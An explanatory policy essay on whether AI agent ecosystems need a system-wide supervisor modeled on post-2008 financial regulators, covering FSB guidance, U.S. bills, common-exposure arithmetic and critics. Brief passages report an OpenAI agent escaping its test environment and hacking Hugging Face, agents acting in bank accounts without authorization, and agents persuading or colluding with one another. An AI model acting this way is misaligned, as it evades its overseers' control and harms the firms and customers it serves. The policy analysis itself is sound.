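# Should AI agents get a macroprudential supervisor? The objections and the replies

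## What macroprudential supervision is and what would be carried over to AI

Macroprudential supervision aims to keep a whole financial system stable. Most financial supervision is microprudential, meaning that examiners check each bank separately to see whether it could pay its debts after a bad year. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments concluded that checking banks individually had not been enough, and they also gave some public bodies the task of overseeing the whole system.

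Several authors now propose a similar supervisor for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as payments, messages or code, with little human review of each step. Nobody has built such a supervisor. The arguments for and against it rely heavily on the record of finance, so this section describes the financial version first.

### How careful banks can weaken each other

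Suppose ten identical banks each hold $100 of the same bonds, owe $95 to depositors and other lenders, and have $5 of capital, which absorbs losses before any lender loses money. The supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets, which all ten banks just meet.

Bond prices fall by 1%. Each bank now has $99 of bonds and still owes $95, so its capital is down to $4, or 4.04% of assets. Raising new capital in a bad week is hard, so the bank shrinks. It sells $19 of bonds to repay debt, which would leave it with $80 of bonds, $76 of debt and $4 of capital, or 5% of assets. An examiner who looked only at this bank would approve of the sale and might well have ordered it.

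But the other nine banks sell on the same day. Together they bring $190 of bonds to market, about a fifth of their holdings, and outside buyers want a discount. Suppose the price drops by another 2%. Each bank then gets $18.62 for the bonds it sells, and the bonds it keeps are worth $78.40. It still owes $76.38, so its capital is $2.02, or 2.6% of assets, well below the 4.04% that made it sell. To get back to 5%, it would have to sell almost half of its remaining bonds, and the other nine banks would have to do the same.

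In this example, any further price drop of more than about 0.8% leaves every bank with a thinner cushion than if none had sold, and a drop of just over 4% wipes out their capital. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real mechanism that economists call a fire sale. No bank behaves recklessly, and a microprudential supervisor who checked the ten banks one at a time would find that each had acted sensibly.

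The bonds in this story are a common exposure, something many firms depend on, so a fault in it affects all of them. Each firm that sells then pushes the price down, which causes losses for the others. A failure that spreads through connections like this is a cascade. Systemic risk is the risk that a shared shock or a cascade disables the whole system.

A macroprudential supervisor would have acted while prices were still stable. Suppose it had required each bank to hold $7 of capital in good years and allowed that to drop to 5% in bad ones. The same 1% fall would then have left each bank with $6 of capital against $99 of bonds, about 6.1%, so no bank would have needed to sell anything.

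### The bodies and their tools

Central bank researchers were discussing macroprudential supervision before the 2008 financial crisis, but few others were. In the crisis, banks around the world lost money on American mortgages, many holders of mortgage investments tried to sell at once, and lenders stopped trusting firms that examiners had recently judged sound. Governments responded by creating new institutions.

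In the United States, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010 as a committee of people who already run other agencies. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of its July meeting lists the Treasury Secretary as chair and, among the attendees, the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the agencies for securities, derivatives, deposit insurance and credit unions. Britain's Financial Policy Committee is part of the Bank of England and can direct the country's financial regulators to act. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the European Union's financial system and issues warnings and recommendations, which national authorities may decline if they explain why. At the international level, the G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the crisis to monitor risks that cross borders, as Martin (2026) recounts in *Cyber risk from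 frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, but the FSB's decisions are not binding.

These bodies differ greatly in power. "A macroprudential supervisor for AI" could therefore mean an office that only publishes warnings or a committee that can give orders. An objection that defeats the case for such a committee may barely apply to the office.

Their main tools, and those of the regulators who work with them, are these:

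- Buffers are extra capital that banks build up in good years and may run down in bad ones.
- Stress tests are exercises that estimate how banks would fare in an imagined recession or market crash.
- Designation is a formal decision that a firm is systemically important, meaning that its failure would harm the whole system, and it brings stricter rules for that firm.
- Exposure reporting obliges firms to disclose what they own, owe and depend on, so that somebody can add up the answers.
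- Circuit breakers halt trading for a set time when prices fall too far too fast.

Designation is the most contested of these tools in the United States. It allows FSOC to place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The U.S. Senate's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would make FSOC consider alternatives first. FSOC has also been rewriting its guidance on designation, and was still reviewing public comments in July 2026. A proposal to designate AI companies would likely face the same dispute.

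### From banks to agents

The FSB describes agents as systems capable of "planning, reasoning, and executing complex high-level goals" independently. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal and can go wrong at any of them, and that people cannot watch those steps in real time once a firm runs many agents.

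An agent ecosystem is the population of deployed agents that interact, together with the models, clouds and protocols (common formats for exchanging requests, offers and payments) they share. Such an ecosystem can have common exposures, much like the bonds in the example. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) notes that a vendor may change the model underneath its product without adequate notice to the firms that use it. If a thousand firms run agents on that model, they all get the new behavior on the same day, but each sees only its own agents. Failures can also cascade. The FSB warns that a faulty agent can disrupt the databases, software and other agents it connects to, and that several agents may interact in ways nobody anticipated, even without colluding.

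An ecosystem-level supervisor is a proposed public body that would carry out macroprudential supervision of an agent ecosystem. It would collect data from firms on which agents they run, whose models those agents use, and what permissions they have. It would search the data for common exposures, which no single firm can see on its own, and publish warnings when it found them. In stronger versions of the proposal, it could also impose measures on all firms at once, such as a temporary halt on one class of automated transaction.

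Most of the financial tools have fairly clear counterparts for AI. Reporting and circuit breakers carry over. A stress test might switch off a popular model in simulation and record which services stop. A model provider or cloud company on which half the economy relies is an obvious candidate for designation. Buffers are harder to carry over, because an agent has no capital for a regulator to raise from 5% to 7%. The nearest equivalent is probably spare capacity, such as a second model that a firm can switch to or staff who still know how to do the work by hand. Buffers are simpler in banking because of the capital ratio, and there is no agreed equivalent for spare capacity.

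### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Suppose that thousands of retailers, hospitals and haulage firms use purchasing agents that run on the same model. A routine update makes the model slightly more likely to stock up against shortages, and all the agents order a few weeks' extra stock of the same parts at once. Suppliers run out, prices jump, and the agents take the jump as proof of a shortage and order more. A fire sale has the same feedback loop, except that falling prices lead to more selling.

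A financial authority that monitors AI in finance is responsible only for the financial system, so it would have no reason to notice a problem with hospital supplies until a bank was harmed. Monitoring AI in finance is by far the most developed of the three activities, and readers can easily mistake it for supervision of AI in general because central bankers use words like "systemic" and "contagion" when they discuss it.

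Vetting AI models before release is the counterpart of microprudential supervision, with a model in place of a bank. A vetting body would examine each model on its own and ask whether it could help build a weapon, deceive its users or break out of its test environment. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Vetting is meant to catch faults like that. But the model in the purchasing story might pass every test, because it is reasonable for one agent to order a few weeks' extra stock.

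An ecosystem-level supervisor would watch the orders accumulate across firms, and would ideally already know how many of those firms relied on the same model. The dispute over importing macroprudential supervision is about this body. Someone can support AI oversight inside finance, or tests before release, without supporting such a supervisor.

### What financial authorities were doing by late 2026

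The FSB published its *Sound Practices* as a consultation draft on June 10, 2026. The draft offers financial institutions a menu of twelve practices. Four concern how a board and senior managers govern AI across the organization. Six apply to a single use of AI throughout its life, including the first risk assessment, the choice of model, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside vendors.

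The draft identifies macroprudential risks, but its remedies are almost entirely microprudential. Drawing on its 2024 report, the FSB lists four AI-related vulnerabilities that could threaten financial stability, including reliance on a few service providers and correlation between markets. It says reliance on common models and data could make institutions behave alike and worsen a period of stress. Yet each practice concerns how an institution manages its own AI, and nobody has the task of adding up which institutions rely on which model. That may be all a body without binding powers can do. The FSB also says it does not intend to set an international standard, and the law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones.

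The final version, published on October 15, gives firmer advice on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. According to Reuters, the FSB also dropped a guideline that recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees", and instead told firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. All this advice is still addressed to individual firms. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had come closer to addressing the system-wide problem in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Martin reports that the letter urged financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". Bailey's most immediate concern in the letter was cyberattacks.

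Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the fullest official account of what agents might do to finance in a speech in Milan on November 16. The speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), was his fourth devoted entirely to AI within a year. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) sets out two of its arguments. The first is again about common exposure. Traders who use the same few models, trained on overlapping data, may react to news in the same way, and a flaw in those models or a manipulated input would then move the whole market. The second is about deposits. An agent managing a household's savings could notice a better interest rate, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many agents did so together, banks and regulators would have far less time to respond than they do when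 depositors decide one by one.

Barr himself said that autonomous trading by generative AI was not yet widespread. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon. The speech does describe one present problem, as major banks reported that agents had already tried to act in retail accounts without any verifiable authorization from the customer. This is an identity problem that a bank can work on by itself, and it falls short of a run.

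A survey figure that circulated with the speech should be read with similar care. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the Federal Reserve's contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They worried about cyberattacks, the complex financing of the AI industry, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. The last two worries are about AI as an investment and would be just as pressing if AI agents never talked to each other. The same is true of a warning that Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, gave at about the same time, which EconoTimes also covers. He described forced sales by funds with concentrated or leveraged portfolios. This closely resembles the ten banks' fire sale, but the assets were the funds' AI holdings.

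FSOC has an AI working group and has held four roundtables with industry. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* presents the roundtables as a way to find the most valuable uses of AI and scale them up while preserving safety and soundness, so they combine promotion with oversight. According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), participants at the April 2026 roundtable saw opportunities for standards on "interactions among agents", and some suggested a sandbox, a shared test environment in which firms could pool data and try out AI tools under simulated market conditions. The sandbox, which is still only a suggestion, would be the closest thing yet to a stress test for an agent ecosystem, but it would cover only financial services.

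### What the bills in Congress would create

The U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (S. 5358, 2026) is the bill closest to a macroprudential design. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced it on August 6. It would amend the law that established FSOC to give the council duties regarding AI. PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary from a legislation-tracking service, describes the provisions. FSOC would have 180 days to report on AI threats to financial stability, including those from autonomous agents, and could ask the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to study how firms use AI. Exercises with private firms would simulate AI-driven market disruption. The Securities and Exchange Commission would also have 180 days to write rules requiring brokers, dealers and other market participants to test and monitor their AI, limit its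 permissions and keep humans in charge of it.

The bill includes a data study, a search for shared threats, public warnings and something like a stress test. In another sector, this would be a fair description of an ecosystem-level supervisor. But the bill's official title limits FSOC's new duties to AI "in the financial sector", so they would not cover the hypothetical hospitals' purchasing agents.

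*Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would have the Office of Financial Research collect data on financial companies' "AI-related exposures". These are exposures in the strict sense of money at risk, as the bill's sponsors worry about the debt that pays for data centers. A bank could report no such exposure and still run all its agents on a single company's model.

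Warner also has a wider package. PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* counts six new bills in it, besides planned and older ones, on subjects from agents and fraud to data centers. One proposal, still a discussion draft in late August, is called the AI AGENT Act. The American Fintech Council's *AFC Letter in Support of AI Agent Act* (2026) gives its full name as the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Judging by that title, the draft is about whether platforms must let agents in, which would tend to increase the number of connections between agents and firms. A law on access is different from a supervisor of those connections, though the two could coexist.

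According to PYMNTS, Warner's package also covers the cybersecurity of frontier models, a subject that extends well beyond finance. But an examiner can check the security of models one developer at a time, so this work is closer to vetting than to supervising an ecosystem.

S. 5358 and the Warren and Blumenthal bill would have officials look across many firms at once, but only in finance, and neither would create an ecosystem-level supervisor. Congress could later extend that kind of task to other sectors and give it to a committee of existing regulators, the form it chose for the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC).

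## The case for supervising the whole ecosystem

The idea of an AI version of the post-2008 bodies predates the bills now before Congress by about three years. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, called it "technoprudentialism" and modeled it on the work of the FSB and the International Monetary Fund. Ian Bremmer founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the first people to ask for this kind of oversight, was then running Inflection, an AI company that it would have covered.

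Bremmer and Suleyman's plan included a scientific panel on AI and an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China. The part closest to macroprudential supervision was a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would bring together national regulators and international standard-setters to look for weaknesses that could spread and to coordinate the response to an AI crisis. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compared to systemically important banks. Unlike the Financial Stability Board, whose decisions are not binding, it could take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded, or direct national authorities to do so.

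Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) makes plain that the stability they had in mind was geopolitical. They feared that a single "breakout" model could wreak havoc, so a gap in one country's rules would endanger every other country. The ten banks posed a different problem, because none of them was dangerous by itself. A board that was good at catching one rogue model might still overlook thousands of individually harmless agents that all depended on the same supplier. But the board's design does carry over to agents. It is a standing body that looks across companies and borders and pays most attention to the few companies the rest rely on.

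The most detailed comparison with finance comes from Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics (LSE). His OECD working paper with Cohen, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (2026), examines what digital regulators can learn from the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance. The paper contains eighteen case studies, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). In these cases, supervisors knew less than the firms they oversaw and were slow to recognize systemic risk. They often intervened after business practices were entrenched, and they coordinated badly across borders. They also had trouble making their rules effective, and the rules quickly became outdated.

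In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech notes that before 2008, firms outside the banking rules did some $60 trillion of bank-like business almost entirely out of regulators' sight. When short-term funding froze, the losses spread to money-market funds that held trillions more. Paech concludes that governments have to make such activity visible in advance by imposing reporting duties, like those they eventually imposed for derivatives. He wants regulators to have the power to act on a forecast of harm, before the digital equivalent of a bank run. He also wants rules to treat activities alike when they create the same risk, whatever a firm calls them.

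Paech also draws a lesson about preparation. Officials improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but they had procedures to follow when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, and he judges the result comparatively orderly. A crisis plan for agents might settle who can order a halt, who must tell the affected firms, and which services to restore first. It would help even a supervisor who had not seen the crisis coming.

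Paech thinks that digital regulators have a harder task than financial ones. After 2008, supervisors could agree on stability as their goal, but governments disagree deeply about privacy, competition and free expression online. This counts against the hope in Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) that AI oversight could sit "above" geopolitics. But an ecosystem-level supervisor would have a narrower job than regulating the whole digital economy. Two countries that disagree about free speech may still both want to know whether a faulty update could stop deliveries to their hospitals. Paech also warns that delay makes bad practices harder to undo, and expects the work to need resources on the scale of the post-2008 reforms. His evidence supports gathering data and preparing powers early, but because it comes from finance, it does not show how likely agents are to cause a crisis.

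Mendonca and Baily (2026), in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*, are more specific about tools. Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, and Mendonca advised the governor of California. They accept that no post-crisis tool transfers directly to AI, and propose three adaptations:

- Designation would identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers that have become critical to the financial system, and would come with disclosure.
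- Resilience requirements would take the place of capital. A designated AI provider would have to demonstrate spare systems, the ability to switch over when one fails, and "genuine substitutability". Financial firms would face limits on how far they could rely on one provider, much as banks face limits on lending to one borrower.
- Stress tests would cover correlated failures, such as the loss of a major cloud provider, a regulator's action against a dominant model, or a disruption of chip supplies. Financial firms that use AI in critical functions would have to show that they could absorb the shock.

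Their main evidence of danger is market concentration. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold roughly 88% of the market for language models sold to businesses. Their evidence that the financial tools work is weaker. They point to a sharp fall in American bank failures after the reforms, but failures would probably have fallen anyway once the crisis had passed.

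The resilience requirement is the most useful of the three ideas for agents, because it would make providers keep spare capacity, which might serve the same purpose as a bank's buffers. But a second model is little help if it has the same fault as the first. Mendonca and Baily also limit their plan to the financial system, where they consider the risk from AI manageable. They worry more about lost jobs. They do not extend their tools to protecting hospitals or supply chains.

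### Why checks on single firms could miss the danger

The case for a system-wide supervisor is that firms do not pay for the harm their failure does to others, and no single firm can see the whole system. Checks on one firm at a time will therefore miss part of the risk, even if every check is competent.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a software company runs agents that connect to ten customers, and a break-in at the company can spread to them. Each additional unit of protection, such as a tighter limit on what the agents may do, lowers the company's expected losses by $1 and each customer's by 10 cents. The unit is worth $2 to the eleven firms together, but only $1 to the company that pays for it. If the cost of each further unit rises steadily from zero, the company stops buying when the next unit costs $1. The group would be best off if the company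 continued until the next unit cost $2, which would mean twice as much protection.

These figures are invented, but they follow a theorem from Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board. Their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their model, each firm underinvests in protection by an amount that depends on its reach. Reach includes every route by which a compromise could spread from that firm to others, with longer routes counting for less. The shortfall is zero for a firm that cannot infect any other and largest for a firm at the center of the network.

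Nagaraj and Lee stress that a pact among well-intentioned firms would not solve this. A pact could help in some problems of shared security, where each firm would protect itself properly if it trusted the others to do the same. But in their model, each firm's cheapest choice is the same whatever its neighbors do, so it would go on underspending after signing. The remaining remedies are to cut the connections or to require a minimum level of protection that is higher for firms with greater reach.

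The model leaves out contracts and liability law. If the ten customers could recover their losses from the software company, it would have a reason to buy more protection. But they would have to prove where the failure began, which can be hard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a bank or other business uses the result. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while the business using it may not know those weaknesses. The deployers in between are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Companies withhold some knowledge for commercial reasons, and some faults arise only from the combination of parts, so nobody knows about them until the system is running.

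Firms may also have reasons not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence a regulator can later use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. This strengthens the case for reporting duties that apply to everyone. The incentive also matters for the remedy Nagaraj and Lee favor, a minimum that rises with a firm's reach. Setting that minimum requires knowing which firms connect to which, and no firm in the chain knows this.

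Current AI rules mostly apply to models individually. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that in decades of research on finance, systemic risk has been traced to the interactions between parts. The threshold can exclude a small model deep inside critical infrastructure and include a huge one that few institutions rely on. The Act lists other criteria for designation, but Hacker and colleagues argue that these are also tied to the most advanced models.

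They would have regulators look for problems at four levels. A widely adopted model may fail everywhere at once. Several models may fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. A model may feed harmful content into a large platform. An institution such as a police force may build a model's errors into its decisions. The first two are closest to the ecosystem supervisor's job.

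Reed and colleagues add that financial authorities designed their macroprudential tools for human failures, and that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. They go too far in claiming that people act in unison only on purpose, since the ten banks did not plan their fire sale. But the argument still holds, because agents could make this old problem faster and more uniform.

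### The arithmetic of common exposure

Insurers rely on unrelated losses averaging out. One house may burn down this year, but the average loss across a million scattered houses is quite predictable. A common exposure weakens this effect by an amount given by a short formula.

Take K agents, each with losses that vary from month to month. Let s² be the variance of one agent's loss, which measures how widely it swings around its average. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' losses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they move in lockstep. The variance of the average loss per agent is then:

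s² × (r + (1 − r)/K)

The formula follows from the variance of the total loss. Each of the K agents contributes s² to that variance, and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different agents contributes rs². The average loss is the total divided by K, so dividing the variance of the total by K² and simplifying gives the variance of the average.

| Number of agents (K) | Variance of the average if r = 0 | Variance of the average if r = 0.2 |
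|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 s² | 1.000 s² |
| 10 | 0.100 s² | 0.280 s² |
| 1,000 | 0.001 s² | 0.201 s² |

As more agents join, the variance shrinks toward zero if their losses are unrelated, but it never falls below 0.2 s² if the losses have a correlation of only 0.2. Going from 10 such agents to 1,000 therefore helps little. The 1,000 agents spread risk about as well as five with unrelated losses would, and the standard deviation of their total loss is about 14 times what it would be if their losses were unrelated.

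An examiner who tests one agent can estimate s². The test reveals nothing about r, which only appears when someone compares many agents over the same period. Two ecosystems could produce identical results in every single-agent test and belong in different columns of the table. Supporters of system-wide supervision can therefore claim that their body would measure something the existing checks leave out. (Nagaraj and Lee apply the same formula to groups of AI monitors, which can share blind spots.)

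The formula also suggests that a supervisor might reduce the problem by spreading agents across different models. Suppose the 1,000 agents are split equally among five models, with a correlation of 0.2 between agents on the same model and none between agents on different ones. The variance of the average falls by four-fifths, to about 0.041 s². This is the most favourable scenario for diversity. If the five developers trained their models on much the same data, the models' faults would probably overlap and the gain would be smaller.

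### Shared shocks and contagion

A supervisor cares mostly about bad months, but variance reflects good and bad months alike. In the second chapter of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee therefore use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. They imagine a fleet, meaning a population of agents that share a model. Each agent's own small losses average 0.15 per period. In 3% of periods, a shared shock such as a bad model update adds a loss of 1 to every agent, which raises the average loss over all periods to 0.18.

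In a very large fleet, the agents' separate losses average out almost exactly to 0.15, so only the shared shock makes a period bad. Out of 100 periods, the worst five will include the three with a shock. The shock adds 3/5 to the average loss in those five, bringing it to 0.75. That is about four times the average over all periods, and a larger fleet does not reduce it. Without the shared shock, the loss in the worst periods would be little more than 0.15.

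A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee say that all their parameters are illustrative and warn against reading them as forecasts. More generally, they find that the extra loss in bad periods disappears only if the shared shock does. They conclude that governments should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because watching for trouble would not be enough and agents have no equivalent of bank capital to absorb the loss.

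A model also becomes a more attractive target as more agents share it, because an attack on it does more damage. The gain from breaking into a single firm's agent stays the same however many other agents exist. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an attacker who wants disruption prefers the shared model once it serves five agents, while a profit-seeking attacker who fears retaliation prefers it only once it serves 36. These numbers are also invented, but the growing incentive to attack popular models is a reason to designate their providers and supervise them directly, as Mendonca and Baily propose.

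Failures can also spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee find that outbreaks die out when the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises, is below 1. If each agent connects to ten others and a compromise crosses 5% of connections, the ratio is 0.5. When the ratio is above 1, an outbreak can spread to a fixed share of the fleet, whether the fleet has ten thousand agents or ten million.

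Near the threshold, a small rise in the chance of transmission can make outbreaks much larger. With ten connections per agent and a 9% chance of transmission, an outbreak reaches about ten agents on average. At 12%, a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, and at 20% it reaches about 80%. Each firm might regard a move from 9% to 12% as minor, and none could tell from its own records that the whole population had crossed the threshold. If the fleet is split into four sealed-off segments, the worst outbreak from a single starting point falls from 80% of the fleet to 20%, but an attacker with a foothold in every segment can still reach 80%. These figures are based on random connections, whereas real networks have hubs, such as a popular payment service, which usually make it easier for an outbreak to take hold.

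A compromised agent can also spread harm by persuasion. It may ask another agent to make a payment, wording the request to look authorized, and the second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions. Suppose technical routes alone give a ratio of 0.8, which is safe, and persuasion adds 0.4. The combined ratio is 1.2, which puts the fleet over the threshold even though it has passed every network audit. The two figures can be added only if a persuaded agent can also spread the technical compromise. Otherwise the larger figure applies, and the fleet stays below the threshold.

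Using many different models does not remove every shared risk either. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet in which each agent runs its own model and suffers unrelated losses, but is influenced by its peers. The share of the average peer's behavior that passes through to each agent is 10% in calm periods and 60% in rare stressed periods. The average loss in the worst 5% of periods is then 0.292, against 0.173 overall. The agents share only a tendency to follow their peers more under stress. Whether real agents do this is an open question, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture.

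### Have agent populations failed together?

The best-known case of automated systems failing together is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in some 15 minutes as trading programs reacted to each other's sales, then recovered most of it the same day. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the crash to illustrate destabilizing dynamics. The crash shows that programs can produce a cascade faster than people can intervene. But those programs were far simpler than current agents, and the crash happened in a market, where falling prices give everyone the same signal to sell.

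More recent incidents only partly fit the argument. Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the platform X. This is an example of common exposure, because one model's fault affected a great many people, but the harm did not cascade from agent to agent. The escape of an OpenAI agent from its test environment in July 2026 was not a cascade either, because it involved only one agent.

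Hammond and colleagues' report mainly describes what could go wrong. *New Report*, a summary by the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose staff led the work, lists three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate where they should not, for example by fixing prices. It lists network effects among the causes, meaning that a small change in the connections between agents can dramatically shift the behavior of the whole. Nagaraj and Lee's threshold is a mathematical example. Hammond and colleagues also complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and they call for testing groups of them.

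Some of their evidence comes from simulations. In one, a malicious input spreads between agents during routine exchanges, and the number of steps it needs to take over the network grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, infecting a thousand agents takes about ten steps and infecting a million takes about twenty. In another experiment, populations of agents based on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini played a cooperation game over several generations, and the populations differed in how well they cooperated. Testing a single agent would not have produced these results. But the settings were artificial. The researchers decided which agents interacted, and the agents had none of the spending limits or human approvals that a firm might impose.

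*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) is more theoretical still. It presents scenarios in which agents interact in electricity grids and welfare services, diagrams how a failure would unfold step by step, and uses the scenarios to classify systemic risks. These scenarios could help a supervisor design stress tests outside finance, where there are few precedents, but they cannot show how often such failures would occur.

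The most direct test of whether agents follow the crowd is somewhat reassuring. Nagaraj and Lee describe experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a trading exercise that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. The models followed their own clue 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own clue and copy the others, made up at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

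Other results from the same experiments were less comforting. When the researchers told the models to maximize profit, as a firm probably would, the models began to follow the crowd in some of the situations where doing so was profitable, but they also made more unprofitable copycat trades. A supervisor would therefore need to know how firms instruct their agents as well as which models they use. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments under stress, the condition that matters most for Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture.

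Hansen and Lee also swapped the colors on the clues, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, but left the stated probabilities unchanged. About a quarter of all decisions then became errors, with models buying on bad news and selling on good. The researchers think the models had absorbed the human convention about red and green. While a person with this quirk would be just one bad trader, every agent that runs on the same model is likely to share it.

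## The case against, from two directions

Some opponents of a central AI supervisor share its supporters' worry about agents that all run on the same model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular model can exploit it in every application using that model. They compare the danger to the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But they conclude that governments should spread control over AI more widely, with several regulators instead of one.

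Other critics want tighter control than a macroprudential supervisor would provide. They object that financial regulation is the wrong model because its tools deal with monetary losses, and agents can do harm that money can't undo. For the most serious risks, some want governments to decide which AI systems companies may release.

Few writers in either group discuss macroprudential supervision of agents. Most argue about AI agencies, licenses or liability in general, so applying their arguments here takes some inference.

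### What a central body would have to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is practical, local and scattered among many people, so a central planner can never collect it. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies this argument to AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He thinks officials who lack local knowledge fall back on crude, uniform rules, which special interests then learn to exploit.

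One of the hypothetical purchasing agents might order three extra weeks of gloves because its hospital is about to open a ward, while another places the same order because it has misread a news story. A supervisor would see two identical orders in its data, and a halt on unusual purchases would block the justified order along with the mistaken one.

Critics of macroprudential policy in finance make the same complaint. An essay on the Cato Institute's website accuses the policy's supporters of assuming "omniscient regulators". Allan Malz, a former vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes a more measured case in *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts* (2019). He objects that the tools require regulators to know the financial system in unrealistic detail and to predict the tools' effects. He would first tackle the causes of crises directly, by making banks hold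 more capital and ending the expectation that governments will rescue the largest ones, and then ask which other tools are needed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make firms bear the cost of their own failures before anyone sets up a body to watch the system.

Hayek's argument is a weak objection to letting the supervisor collect data and a much stronger objection to letting it issue commands. To find common exposures, the supervisor must know which firms run agents on which models, and firms can look that up in their contracts and logs. It could count the hospitals that depend on one supplier without understanding their wards, but it would need local knowledge to decide whether to halt their orders.

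A supervisor's mistakes also affect every firm it regulates. Suppose 100 firms independently choose safeguards for their agents, and each choice has a 5% chance of being faulty. On average, five firms end up with a bad safeguard, and there is practically no chance that all 100 do. If a supervisor orders every firm to use the same safeguard, also with a 5% chance of being faulty, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every firm has a bad safeguard and a 95% chance that none does. Better engineers might cut the risk to 1%, which would reduce the average to one firm but leave a 1% chance that every firm has a bad safeguard.

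This is the problem of common exposure again, except that everyone now depends on the regulator. It counts against the supervisor only if firms would otherwise choose products independently. The estimate that three companies hold about 88% of the business market for language models suggests that many would not. A supervisor could also require firms to show that they can recover from a failure, and let them choose their own products.

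### Existing law, bargaining and resilience

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends what he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as the idea that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted this "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one. He credits America's lead in computing to decisions Congress made in the 1990s to let digital technology develop without heavy regulation. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes him as saying that the country had no Federal Internet Agency then and "does not need a Department of AI now."

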